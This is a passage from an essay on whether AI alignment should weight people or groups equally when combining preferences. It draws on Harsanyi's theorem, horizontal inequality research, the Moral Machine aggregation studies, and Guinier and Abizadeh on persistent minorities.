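Justice John Harlan, in dissent, conceded that people vote and acres don't, but argued that legislators represent people by speaking for their economic, social and political interests, many of which depend on where people live. He listed ten considerations, including history and the balance between town and country, that he thought the majority had excluded without stating any principle. Harlan has a point that a headcount ignores how interests cluster. But clustering doesn't determine how much weight each cluster should have, and one seat per county gives the smallest counties the most weight per head, whatever their interests. Justice Tom Clark thought that if one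 house followed population, the other might depart from it on some rational basis to give different elements of the state a voice.

The decision interprets the American constitution and doesn't bind AI developers. But its argument that giving someone's vote more weight amounts to giving them an extra vote applies with little change to a rule for combining people's values.

### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

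Some writers look for a firmer foundation in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), states three conditions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person follows expected utility theory. Each outcome then has a number, its utility for that person, and one lottery is better for her than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
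- The overall ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility theory.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = sum over i of a_i × u_i, with every a_i above zero

By the third condition, two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities in the two lotteries. Because the overall ranking also follows expected utility theory, the overall value must be halfway between the two lotteries' overall values. With a biased coin, both are the corresponding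 weighted averages instead. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities has this property for every mixture, apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect comparisons.

The weights a_i can be any positive numbers. This is easy to miss because Harsanyi's result can also be written as an unweighted sum. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so if W = 3u₁ + u₂, we can triple the first person's scale and write W as a plain sum of the new numbers without changing the ranking. Equal weights mean something only if there is a common scale for comparing people, and even then they require a further assumption of symmetry between people. Greaves accepts this criticism, although she defends Harsanyi against a different one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, prove a later theorem that comes closer to classical utilitarianism, but they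 too concede that they haven't shown that the weights are equal.

The equal-group mean is a weighted sum of individual rewards, and all of its weights are positive. If the rewards are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, it therefore satisfies all three of his conditions with individual people as the units.

The theorem's conditions also don't require the units to be persons, so it supports adding up the interests of whatever units we start with. Suppose each group ranks lotteries by its members' average expected utility. These rankings follow expected utility theory, so the same proof yields a weighted sum over groups, and assuming symmetry between groups makes their weights equal.

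Harsanyi thought he could derive the plain average over persons without any additional ethical postulate, as *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes. He relied on another argument, in which an impartial observer compares states of society without knowing who she will be, and has an equal chance of being each person. If she maximizes expected utility, she ranks the states by average utility. But the equal weights come from the equal chances. If she instead draws a group at random and then a member of that group, the same reasoning leads her to the equal-group mean. With the original groups of six and four, she has an 8.3% chance of being any given member of A and a 12.5% chance for each member of B. An individualist will object that this observer isn't impartial between the ten people. That will persuade only readers who already think impartiality is owed to persons, so the argument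 for counting people equally has to rest on whose interests matter.

Anyone who cites Harsanyi to support counting persons must also give up inequality aversion or justify keeping it. If the rewards are utilities in his sense, a person-level rule with p below 1 violates one of his conditions. Greaves describes two defenses of inequality aversion. Some critics reject the third condition because they think equality matters in itself. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argue that well-being may be a different quantity from Harsanyi's utility, in which case a sum of utilities could still give priority to people with low well-being.

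AI researchers have begun to rely on Harsanyi's theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average utility as the target for alignment and cites Harsanyi in support. His theorem gives a reason to add utilities, but the equal weights come from the choice to average over people.

### When people have unequal stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey count individual people but reject equal votes as a general rule. They propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", where a person's stake is the difference the decision makes to her interests. Strong feelings alone don't increase it. They think citizens have roughly equal stakes in a national election, so equal votes are fair there. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let many people with little to lose override a few with a lot to lose. Christiano's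 reason for equal power was that it gives people's interests equal consideration, and equal votes don't do that in such cases.

The principle also explains why other people have no vote on what someone believes, and why a town decides local matters without asking the rest of the country.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support it with a theorem about weighted majority voting. In a choice between two options, each person gets votes equal to the difference the choice makes to her interests. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total of interests wins. In the ten-person example, the six have a stake of 0.2 each and the four a stake of 0.25, so X wins by 1.2 to 1.0. X also wins under the person-level mean.

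They also allow the stakes to give priority to the worse off, by first transforming everyone's interests with a function that makes a gain matter more the lower a person starts. With the function −1/r, each of the six has a stake of about 0.57 and each of the four about 0.96. Y now wins by 3.85 to 3.43, and it also wins under the person-level rule with p = −1. Votes in proportion to stakes are unequal, but they reproduce a rule that gives every person the same fixed weight.

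These votes have to be recalculated for each pair of options, since someone may care a lot about the choice between A and B but hardly at all about the choice between B and C. The equal-group rule gives members of small groups the same extra weight on every question, even when they have less at stake than anyone else.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we would still need a vote even if we could measure stakes this precisely, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they favour. A developer may know, for example, that a model's answers about sign language matter most to deaf people, but still have to ask them which answers are better. They admit that exact measurement is often impractical, and offer the principle as a guideline. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious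 objections, and defend weighting votes by a criterion based on personal autonomy instead. The dispute is about how many votes each person should have, and group size plays no part in it.

Standard AI training can do the opposite of what Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when the features of answers follow a normal distribution, fitting one reward model gives more weight to people whose choices are uncertain. As someone's preferences become stronger and her choices more predictable, her weight falls towards zero. In their simplest example, an option has a utility of 1 for 70% of people and −M for the other 30%, while the alternative has a utility of 0. Once M reaches 3, the option's average utility is negative, but the fitted model still scores it above the alternative, however large M becomes.

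Aouad and colleagues' own method learns only which answer wins each comparison more often. In a test with simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Their proof that it works assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, which isn't true in the 70/30 example. The first option still wins 51% to 53% of comparisons in that example, so the new method would choose it as well. A method that gives people less weight because their choices are predictable isn't counting everyone equally, even though predictable choices don't prove that someone has a large stake.

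### The most populous countries

Counting each person equally worldwide would give India and China, with about 1.4 billion people each, a little over a third of the total weight together. Critics can object that a few large countries would then impose their values on everyone else. Giving every country equal weight would be a drastic remedy, because each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 inhabitants would count as much as about 140,000 Indians. Warren thought a ratio of ten to one was extraordinary.

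The objection also assumes that everyone in a country has the same opinion. If Indians disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with foreigners, they don't form a bloc that can outvote anybody, and a Tuvaluan is about as likely as an Indian to be on the winning side.

A more moderate proposal gives larger countries more weight, but less than in proportion to their population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask how much weight national delegates should have if every citizen is to have equal influence on the result. If citizens' preferences are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the country's population, so a country with 100 times as many people gets ten times the weight. The older reasoning for yes-or-no votes shows why. In a country of n voters,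 one person's chance of tipping the national majority is proportional to 1/√n, so the delegate's influence must grow with √n to make up for it. Poland lobbied for square-root weights in the EU's Council of Ministers in June 2007, as Maaser and Napel recount elsewhere.

Kurz and colleagues also find that the square-root result is fragile, because when opinion divides along national lines, equal influence soon requires weights proportional to population. Large countries could dominate mainly when they vote as blocs, and in that case equal influence for each citizen gives no reason to reduce their weight. The square-root rule is also designed for delegates who each cast a whole country's vote, whereas a developer who has individual answers can count them directly.

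Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle deals with part of the worry by limiting what the whole world decides together. They want local people to settle local questions and some kind of world government to settle issues with worldwide consequences. For AI, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, or that developers could collect everyone's feedback first and then sort people into groups with separate systems. They warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

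Some questions would remain common to everyone, such as what a widely used model should refuse to do for any user. Indians would have about a sixth of the weight on these questions because they are about a sixth of the people who have to live with the answer. An Indian who loses has the same complaint as a Tuvaluan who loses. Populous countries are also far from dominating current datasets. PRISM is tilted towards two Western countries, and Japan outweighed India in Ramesh and colleagues' survey data.

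Government control over people's answers is a more serious problem than population size. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider threats and manipulation illegitimate sources of power, and want to eliminate or counteract them as far as possible. A person-level rule treats each answer as that person's own judgment, so a government that can dictate what a billion people say gains the weight of a billion people. Equal weights for countries would reduce the largest governments' share, but would let the government of a very small country gain as much weight as the largest by controlling a few thousand answers.

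## Does inequality between groups call for group votes?

A rule that counts every person equally may still leave one ethnic or religious group far behind another. The development economist Frances Stewart calls such gaps between groups *horizontal inequality*. In *Horizontal Inequalities* (2002), she contrasts it with *vertical inequality*, which is inequality among all the individuals or households in a society. She complains that development policy addressed only the vertical kind and measured how many people were poor, not who they were. She includes gaps in income, land, schooling, housing, seats in government and treatment by the police.

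Measures of vertical inequality, which compare individuals, are a poor guide to these gaps between groups. Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2005), in *Why Horizontal Inequalities Matter*, compared vertical and horizontal inequality in years of education across districts of Indonesia, grouping people by religion. In 88 religiously mixed districts, most measures of horizontal inequality had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.54 with measures of vertical inequality. The correlation almost disappeared when they added 186 districts with little religious diversity, but those districts have hardly any religious gap to measure.

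### Stewart's reasons

Such gaps can be unfair. If one group has systematically less access to education, for example, its children learn less than other children of equal merit, and most of them can't leave the group. Stewart concentrates on groups that are hard to leave, because where people can switch easily, members of a badly off group will do so until the gap closes. A Kikuyu in Kenya, for instance, can't simply become a Luo. A gap can also outlast the discrimination that caused it because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, poor parents have less education to pass on and people rely heavily on contacts within their own group.

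Stewart also argues that a group's position directly affects its members' wellbeing. Someone who is doing well may still suffer if her group is poor or despised, because the group is part of her identity. The group's poverty may also make her expect to fall back into poverty. Stewart and colleagues cite studies in South Africa and Peru, where people tended to be happier when average incomes in a local reference group were higher, and less happy when more distant groups had higher incomes. They leave open how much a group's position contributes to a member's welfare, and call for more research.

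The person-level rule can account for this effect. If a woman is worse off because of her group's position, her reward should be lower, and the rule counts that loss for her and for every other member. Giving the group extra weight for the same reason would count the loss twice.

Comparison data may not contain evidence that an assistant serves some groups worse than others. Someone who compares two answers about mortgages can't see that, over thousands of conversations, the assistant gives worse advice to people who write the way she does. The developer has to look for that gap separately.

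Stewart's most dramatic reason for concern about inequality between groups is that it can lead to violent conflict. Leaders can use a gap between groups to mobilize people, especially when the leaders themselves are shut out of political power. One of her nine case studies is the Mexican state of Chiapas, where the illiteracy rate was more than twice the national rate. In 1994 an armed movement under Indigenous leadership took control of four municipalities there. Stewart picked countries with severe inequality between groups, so her cases illustrate how it can lead to violence but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

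### Group inequality and civil war

Earlier statistical studies had found no clear link between civil war and income inequality among individuals. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that the usual indicators, including the Gini coefficient for incomes, do not capture political exclusion. The largest early test of Stewart's idea was *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011), which compared groups worldwide.

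They started from a list of ethnic groups that had a political organization or faced political discrimination. Survey data on these groups' incomes were patchy, so they laid maps of where each group lived over a global grid of economic output in 1990. Dividing a group's output by its population gave its income per head, g, which they compared with the country's average, G:

inequality = [ln(g / G)]²

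The result is zero for a group with average income, and a group with half the average income gets the same result as a group with twice the average.

They then recorded when each group became involved in a new civil war between 1991 and 2005. A group counted as involved if a rebel organization claimed to fight at least partly on its behalf and a significant number of its members took part. The main analysis covered groups of at least 500,000 people. It had 3,967 observations, each for one group in one year, but only 42 outbreaks. The regression controlled for national income and for the group's size relative to those in power, among other things.

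The coefficient on inequality was 1.73 (standard error 0.26), so the odds of an outbreak of fighting were about 2.3 times as high for a group with half or twice the average income as for a group at the average. At a third or three times the average, the odds were about eight times as high. Exclusion from executive power had a coefficient of 1.17 (standard error 0.34), which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. When Cederman and colleagues separated poor groups from rich ones, both fought more often than groups near the average.

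The estimate hardly changed when they left out groups already at war in 1990. When they extended the data back to 1946, it fell to 0.66 but remained statistically significant. They still advise some caution because there were few outbreaks. The income data come from a single year, and for countries such as Myanmar they are too coarse to show much difference between groups. Four years later, Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann wrote in *Triangulating horizontal inequality* (2015) that the link remained controversial, partly because group differences in development are hard to measure.

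Even if we accept these estimates, they don't show that groups should have equal votes. Rich groups fought more often too, and an equal-group rule gives extra weight to small groups whether they are rich or poor. The result on exclusion is closer to the question, but Cederman and colleagues counted a group as included even if it was only a junior partner in government. They compared having some power with having none, so their result doesn't show whether an equal share is safer than a proportional one. Control of a state also matters far more to most groups than their weight in a chatbot's training data, so the risk of war is a weak reason for choosing that weight.

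### What a list of individuals hides

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gives a reason to compare groups that doesn't depend on the risk of violence. In *Equality of Whom?* (2002), she argues that comparing groups reveals structural injustice that comparing only individuals hides.

In each of two hypothetical societies of 100 people, 50 people have a reward of 0.8 and 50 have a reward of 0.4. In the first society, groups A and B each have 25 people at each level. In the second, everyone at 0.8 belongs to A and everyone at 0.4 belongs to B. Any rule that depends only on the rewards, not on who receives them, must rank the two societies as equally good. But most people who knew how the rewards were split between the groups would suspect that something in the second society was disadvantaging B.

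Young would look for the cause in that society's institutions. According to Oxford University Press's *Key Thinker* profile of her, she thinks such inequalities arise from social processes that subordinate a group and so affect all its members, even if no one has singled out individual members for bad treatment.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss made a related argument about the American constitution in his essay "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause". He rejected the view that the clause bans only discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of like cases. According to Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Fiss thought that treating people equally when their social positions are very unequal can preserve or even reinforce the harm. He instead proposed a group-disadvantaging principle, under which, according to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, courts would prohibit laws that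 cause status-harm to disadvantaged groups.

Suppose a city gives every police applicant the same written test and marks it the same way, but Black applicants fail far more often. The test treats like cases alike. Under Fiss's principle, a court would also ask whether the test helps keep a subordinated group subordinated. But the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about such a test, that unequal effects alone don't violate the clause. A developer faces a similar question if an assistant applies one standard of politeness to everybody and therefore refuses more requests from speakers of one dialect.

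An individualist can accept most of this. The difference in pass rates is evidence a court can use to decide where to look. Group membership may also cause harm, if employers or officials treat people worse because of it. But the victims are still particular people, such as the applicants who failed and others whose standing is lower because of practices like this one. Fiss instead places the harm in the status of the group itself. Young agrees that we have to think about this kind of harm in terms of groups, but she finds his concept of a group "too naturalistic and reifying", meaning that it treats groups as things that exist by nature.

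Another question is why a group's low status is an injustice. Fiss objected to some laws that disadvantage immigrants on the grounds that they turn immigrants into pariahs. A respondent in Boston Review asked why immigrants were entitled to equal treatment at all, and answered by appealing to the ban on discrimination that Fiss had set aside. An individualist would answer that each immigrant's interests matter as much as anyone else's.

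The pair of societies is a harder case for the individualist. If everybody's reward is the same in both, she can't say that the second is worse overall for the people in it. She could say that it is unjust because of how the rewards came about, or doubt that the numbers are complete. They would be incomplete if Stewart is right about wellbeing, because members of B would then lose something in the second society that members of B at the same income don't lose in the first. Both replies give a developer reason to find out what causes the gap, but neither implies that members of B should have more votes. An equal-group rule wouldn't give them more anyway, since the groups are the same size.

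Young's own diagnosis doesn't lead directly to group votes either. According to a summary from the University of Colorado (2026), she treats groups as positions in a social structure and thinks that group-based representation alone can't bring emancipation. In her view, the important question is how certain positions come to carry advantage or disadvantage. She defended special representation for oppressed groups in other work, but that is different from giving every group equal weight.

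### Measuring gaps with population shares

A developer can make a rule sensitive to gaps between groups without giving the groups equal weights. Suppose we average the rewards within each group and then take the geometric mean of the two averages. The first society scores 0.6 and the second 0.566, so the first ranks higher. This is because the rule applies inequality aversion to group averages, which it would still do if the groups differed in size and were weighted by population share.

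The economists Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen used this approach for gender in 1995. If women and men have population shares s_w and s_m and average achievements a_w and a_m, their index is

E = (s_w × a_w^(1−ε) + s_m × a_m^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

This is a power mean over two groups with exponent p = 1 − ε, so a higher ε means more inequality aversion. If there are as many women as men, and 60% of women and 80% of men can read, the plain average is 0.70, while the index with ε = 2 is 0.686. A country can raise its score by teaching more people of either sex to read, but at these literacy rates an equal gain for women raises it more.

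There are about as many women as men, so population shares and equal weights give almost the same result for gender. We therefore can't infer from the index which to use for groups of very different sizes. It does show that a measure can penalize gaps between groups and still weight each group by its population.

Stewart and colleagues consider weights for groups of different sizes directly. One of the two measures they recommend is the group coefficient of variation, which shows how far group averages are from the overall average. With a_g for the average of group g, s_g for its population share and a for the overall average, it is

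GCOV = (1/a) × (sum over groups of s_g × (a_g − a)²)^(1/2)

In the first example, where A had 80 people and B had 20, version X gave A 0.8 and B 0.3. The overall average was 0.70, so the GCOV is 0.2 / 0.70, or 0.286. Version Y gave A 0.6 and B 0.7, and its GCOV is only 0.065. The GCOV describes the gap between groups and isn't meant for choosing between models, since a model that gave everyone 0.1 would have a GCOV of zero.

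Stewart and colleagues prefer to weight groups by their share of the population because an unweighted measure would respond equally to the same change whether it affected 0.1% of the population or 60%. They also think population weights make the result less sensitive to how people draw group boundaries. Group size can also matter politically. The Chewas and Tumbukas mobilized against each other in Malawi, where both are large parts of the population, but not in Zambia, where both are relatively small.

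They make an exception for comparisons between two particular groups, where a simple ratio, such as White to Black income in South Africa, may be clearer than any combined measure. This ratio ignores group size, but someone who uses it to describe a gap hasn't decided how much either group should count in a collective decision.

### When the weights reverse the trend

The choice of weights can determine whether inequality appears to be rising or falling. In Stewart and colleagues' South African data, the unweighted GCOV between racial groups rose after 1975 while the population-weighted one fell. They blame a flaw in the unweighted version, which gives groups equal weight but measures their distance from a population-wide average. Black South Africans were the poorest group, and their growing share of the population slowed the growth of that average, so all four groups' incomes grew faster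 than the average.

In *Worlds Apart* (2005), the economist Branko Milanovic found a reversal that doesn't come from this flaw. Inequality between countries' average incomes rose in the last two decades of the twentieth century when he counted every country once, but fell when he weighted countries by population, mainly because China was growing so fast.

A small example shows how both can be true.

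| Country | People | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and poor | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| Small and rich | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Small and poor | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If each country counts once, the coefficient of variation rises from 0.81 to 0.88, because the small poor country falls further behind. With population weights, it drops from 0.86 to 0.69, because 80 of the 100 people live in the country whose income doubled. Each calculation weights the average the same way as the rest of the formula.

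Both trends are real. Counting each country once makes sense for asking whether national economies are converging, since each country is one case. Weighting countries by population is better for asking how people are faring relative to one another, but it still treats everyone in a country as if they had its average income, so Milanovic also measured inequality among all the world's individuals. A developer who wants to know how well a model serves people is asking the second kind of question.

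Giving groups equal weight also fails to target disadvantage, because disadvantaged groups are not always small. In apartheid South Africa, one of Stewart's main examples of horizontal inequality, the oppressed group was the majority. Black South Africans are now roughly four fifths of the population, and White South Africans less than a tenth. If each of the country's four official racial groups had one vote, a White South African would have about ten times as much weight as a Black South African.

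### The people a group average hides

Group averages can hide badly off people at any level of inequality aversion, not only under max-min. Suppose a developer has to choose between these two versions of a model:

| People | Number | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of group A | 60 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| The rest of group A | 20 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Group B | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group A averages 0.70 under X and 0.65 under Y, while B averages 0.60 under both. An equal-group rule that uses plain group averages ranks X above Y at every finite exponent, because A's average is higher under X and B's is the same. The person-level geometric mean includes all hundred individual rewards, twenty of which are 0.1 under X, and is higher for Y (0.640) than for X (0.535).

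A rule that used the same group averages but weighted them by population share would also choose X, so the equal weights don't cause this. The person-level rule also chooses X at p = 1, by 0.68 to 0.64, but switches to Y once p falls below about 0.64. An equal-group rule can also choose Y if it applies inequality aversion within the groups. For example, with geometric means at both levels, Y wins by 0.624 to 0.558.

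But this correction makes the rule insensitive to gaps between groups. In the two societies of 100 people, where A and B are the same size, an equal-group rule with the same exponent at both levels is identical to the person-level rule, so it again ranks the societies as equally good. A developer could compromise by using milder inequality aversion within groups than between them. It seems simpler to use an inequality-averse person-level rule to choose between models, and report each group's average reward alongside the result.

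If the report shows a gap, the remedy depends on the cause. The reward model may predict B's preferences badly, in which case more data from B could close the gap without changing anyone's weight. If A and B want incompatible things, the developer has to decide whose losses matter more, and how badly off people are is a better guide than the size of their group.

This is close to Stewart's own view of policy. She wants governments to monitor and correct gaps between groups, but she doesn't make complete group equality the goal, partly because achieving it might increase inequality between individuals. She writes that the group dimension is "to be added to the individual one, not to replace it". Her argument supports paying attention to gaps between groups, which a developer can do without giving each group one vote.

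## Do lasting minorities need more than their share of votes?

A small group can have a complaint about how decisions go even if it isn't poor. Suppose 80 people in a population of 100 agree with one another on every contested question, and the other 20 always take the opposite side. If a majority vote settles each question, the 20 lose every time, although each of them has one vote like everyone else. A group that keeps losing because the same people outvote it each time is called a *persistent minority*.

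In a second population, 20 people also lose on each of ten questions, but the losers rotate so that everyone loses twice. Both populations have 200 individual losses. In the first, the same 20 people bear all of them. If a person's reward is the share of questions that go her way, the average reward is 0.8 in both populations, but a person-level rule with p = 0.5 gives the first 0.64 and the second 0.80. Inequality aversion can therefore detect a persistent minority without counting groups, but only if the developer applies it to the whole set of questions, because any single question has 80 winners and 20 losers in both populations.

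People who want to help such a group may favor different remedies. Influence in proportion to its size would let the 20 people win about 20 of every 100 contested questions. Influence equal to the majority's would let them win 50. A veto would let them block any change they oppose, but not make changes without the majority's consent. Only equal influence matches the equal-group rule, so an argument for proportional influence or a veto isn't by itself an argument for that rule.

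### What averaging gives a minority

Visitors to the Moral Machine website judged dilemmas such as whether a car with failed brakes should hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to estimate people's *preference vectors*. A preference vector is a list of numbers for how much each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age, counts for or against it. The researchers averaged the vectors and scored the options with the result. If a person's score for an outcome is her reward, this method is the person-level rule at p = 1.

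In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how a minority fares under this method. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same vector. All vectors have length 1, so the two groups' vectors differ only in direction. The angle between them is 0 degrees if the groups agree about everything and 180 degrees if the groups are exact opposites.

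This angle determines how often the groups disagree. A group prefers outcome y to outcome x if the difference between the outcomes' features, y − x, is less than 90 degrees from the group's vector. Feffer and colleagues assume that this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of pairs on which two groups disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees, so groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree on half of all pairs.

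The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. Whenever it ranks a pair differently from the majority, it therefore sides with the minority. The divisions by 180 cancel, and the minority's share of the disputes is

share = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

Suppose the minority is 20% of the population and the groups are 90 degrees apart. If the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1), the average is (0.8, 0.2). Its angle from the majority's vector is the arctangent of 0.2/0.8, or about 14.0 degrees, so the minority wins 14.0/90, or 15.6%, of the disputes. At 150 degrees, the minority's vector is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.63, 0.1), which is 9.1 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority's share drops to 9.1/150, or 6.0%.

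The share falls because the minority's vector now points mostly against the majority's. The opposing part shortens the average vector without changing its direction, and its length doesn't affect which option scores higher.

| Angle between groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes a 20% minority wins | Weight it needs to win 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18.2% | 22% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% | 25% |
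| 120° | 67% | 11.6% | 29% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% | 37% |

Someone who wants the minority to win disputes in proportion to its size therefore has a reason to give its members extra weight. The right amount depends on how much the groups disagree, but the minority's total share of the weight stays below half at every angle. Equal group weights put the average halfway between the groups, so the minority wins 50% of the disputes at any angle short of 180 degrees.

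The number of disputes won may not be the right measure, though. Under averaging, the 20% minority wins a dispute exactly when the gap between its members' scores for the two options is more than four times the majority's gap. Under a majority vote on each dilemma, it would win no disputes. If the scores measure what is at stake for people, its wins under averaging may be worth more to the minority than winning a random fifth of the disputes.

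### When people misreport their preferences

These figures assume that each group reports its preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens if each group can report any vector to pull the average towards its true preferences. A 20% minority can turn the average at most 14.5 degrees away from whatever the majority reports. The majority can respond to any vector the minority reports with one that makes the average match the majority's true preferences exactly.

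A pair of reports is stable (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium) if neither group could do better by changing its own report. The majority wins all the disputes in every stable pair. A stable pair exists when the groups are less than about 165 degrees apart for a 20% minority, or less than about 138 degrees apart for a 40% minority. Beyond these limits, at least one group can always do better by changing its report.

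Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. Ordinary annotators are unlikely to know either, but an organized campaign might.

Taking the median of each number in the vectors, instead of the average, removes any individual's incentive to lie, but it also removes the minority's influence. More than half of the population shares the majority's vector, so every median matches the majority's value, and the minority loses every dispute even when everybody is honest.

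*Random dictatorship* does better on both counts. The developer picks one person at random and uses her preferences for everything. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if she is picked. A 20% minority wins 20% of disputes on average, but it has an 80% chance of winning none of them and a 20% chance of winning them all. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who object that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked, which seems especially bad for momentous decisions.

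A developer could draw a new person for each question, which would spread the wins more evenly over time. But the model might then contradict itself on similar questions, and the minority might win on trivial questions and lose on the ones it cares about. The developer would also still have to choose between counting people and counting groups, because drawing one of the two groups first and then a member of it gives the minority a 50% chance.

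### Guinier on taking turns

The legal scholar Lani Guinier argues in *Tests of Political Fairness* that winner-take-all majority rule is unfair where it offers no prospect of reciprocity. A majority normally has a reason to consider the losers' interests, since it may need some of their votes later, but a permanent majority does not. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, she writes that a 49% minority that loses in every district can only hope that the majority will follow the golden rule.

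Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a critical review of Guinier's book of the same name, gives the example of a district with 20 Black voters and 80 white voters, of whom 45 are Democrats and 35 are Republicans. The Democrats can win with six of the Black votes and the Republicans with 16, so both parties have a reason to offer Black voters something. But if the Democrats would lose ten white voters by courting six Black ones, they won't try. In a racially polarized district, Black voters can therefore lose election after election, even though they would hold the balance of power in a less divided one.

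Guinier's main remedy is *cumulative voting*. On a council with five seats, each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. In a town of 100 voters, a minority of 20 can give a single candidate 100 votes. The other 80 voters have 400 votes, too few to put five candidates ahead of that one, so the minority is sure of a seat. Everyone has the same number of votes, and the minority's share of seats matches its share of voters. Guinier prefers this to drawing districts in which a minority is the majority, because voters form their own groups at each election and the government doesn't assign them to one.

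A group with one seat on a five-member council can still lose every vote by four to one. The reviewer doubts that better procedures can do much where the groups' interests really conflict. Guinier's ideal combines proportionality with "taking turns". According to the review, she would also consider requiring more than a simple majority for some policies, and she limits her remedies to extreme cases of racial discrimination at the local level.

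A developer could adapt cumulative voting to let people take turns on decisions. Suppose 80 people in a majority and 20 in a minority each have 100 points to spread over ten questions about how a model should behave, and the side with more points wins each question. If everyone in the majority puts ten points on each question, the majority has 800 points per question. The minority can win any two questions it chooses if each member puts 50 points on each, for a total of 1,000 points per question. If it tries for three, it has only about 667 points per question and loses. This works only while the majority spreads its points evenly. A majority determined to win everything could guess which questions matter most to the minority and put more points there.

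### Do equal votes give equal power?

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh goes further than Guinier and argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that political equality itself sometimes requires unequal voting rules. He thinks members of a persistent minority have less power than other voters even if all votes have the same weight, because they lack what he calls the power of numbers, which people have when others are disposed to act with them. Someone whose preferences usually match the majority's gets her way on many issues, even if she doesn't control the other voters. Institutions such as federalism can make up for this difference in power by counting votes unequally.

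Ingham and Kolodny (2023) reject this explanation in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* They describe an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters that votes regularly on white supremacy, always along racial lines. They agree that each Black voter has a serious objection to this arrangement, but they deny that a single white voter has appreciably more power than a single Black voter. White supremacy would still pass if any one voter, white or Black, switched sides.

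Abizadeh might answer that if a white voter opposed white supremacy, other white voters in her society probably would too. Ingham and Kolodny reply that this confuses correlation with power. They imagine a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he can't make it rain. They argue that to measure a voter's power, we should ask what would happen if she voted differently while everything before her vote stayed the same.

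They also show that, measured this way, a member of a minority can have more power than a member of the majority. In their example, voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5, and voters 2 and 3 usually vote against her too, so she loses most of the time. When voters 2 and 3 join her, she wins three to two and her vote is decisive. By Abizadeh's own measure, she has more power than voter 5 if this happens more than 3/23 of the time, or about 13%.

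This criticism seems right about individual voting power, but it doesn't explain the Black voters' objection. Ingham and Kolodny mention one possible explanation, that the policies oppress Black voters. This seems to be the most important part of the objection, because white supremacy would wrong Black voters even if it were the only vote they lost. The oppression is a reason to take the question off the ballot, regardless of anyone's voting weight.

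Even if unequal power were the problem, group weights would be a crude way to correct it. In yes-or-no votes between two solid blocs, a minority loses every time with 49% of the weight and wins every time with 51%.

Persistent minorities may also be less common than the two-group examples suggest. *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution* (Stojanović, 2026) argues against Abizadeh that frequent referendums by simple majority can dissolve them. People have many identities, so someone who loses as a member of a linguistic minority may win as a tenant or a parent. Stojanović thinks the problem is worst where people can vote only for representatives, who decide everything else. His argument depends on different issues dividing people differently, which may not hold in a deeply polarized society. A developer can check this by measuring how often each person wins across all contested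 questions before giving a group extra weight.

### Power sharing and vetoes

The political scientist Arend Lijphart has long studied how divided societies avoid permanent losers. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) finds the same pattern in agreements from the Netherlands in 1917 to South Africa in 1994. The government includes representatives of all the important groups, and each group runs its own affairs as far as possible. Groups receive seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and they have a formal or informal veto over only the most vital matters.

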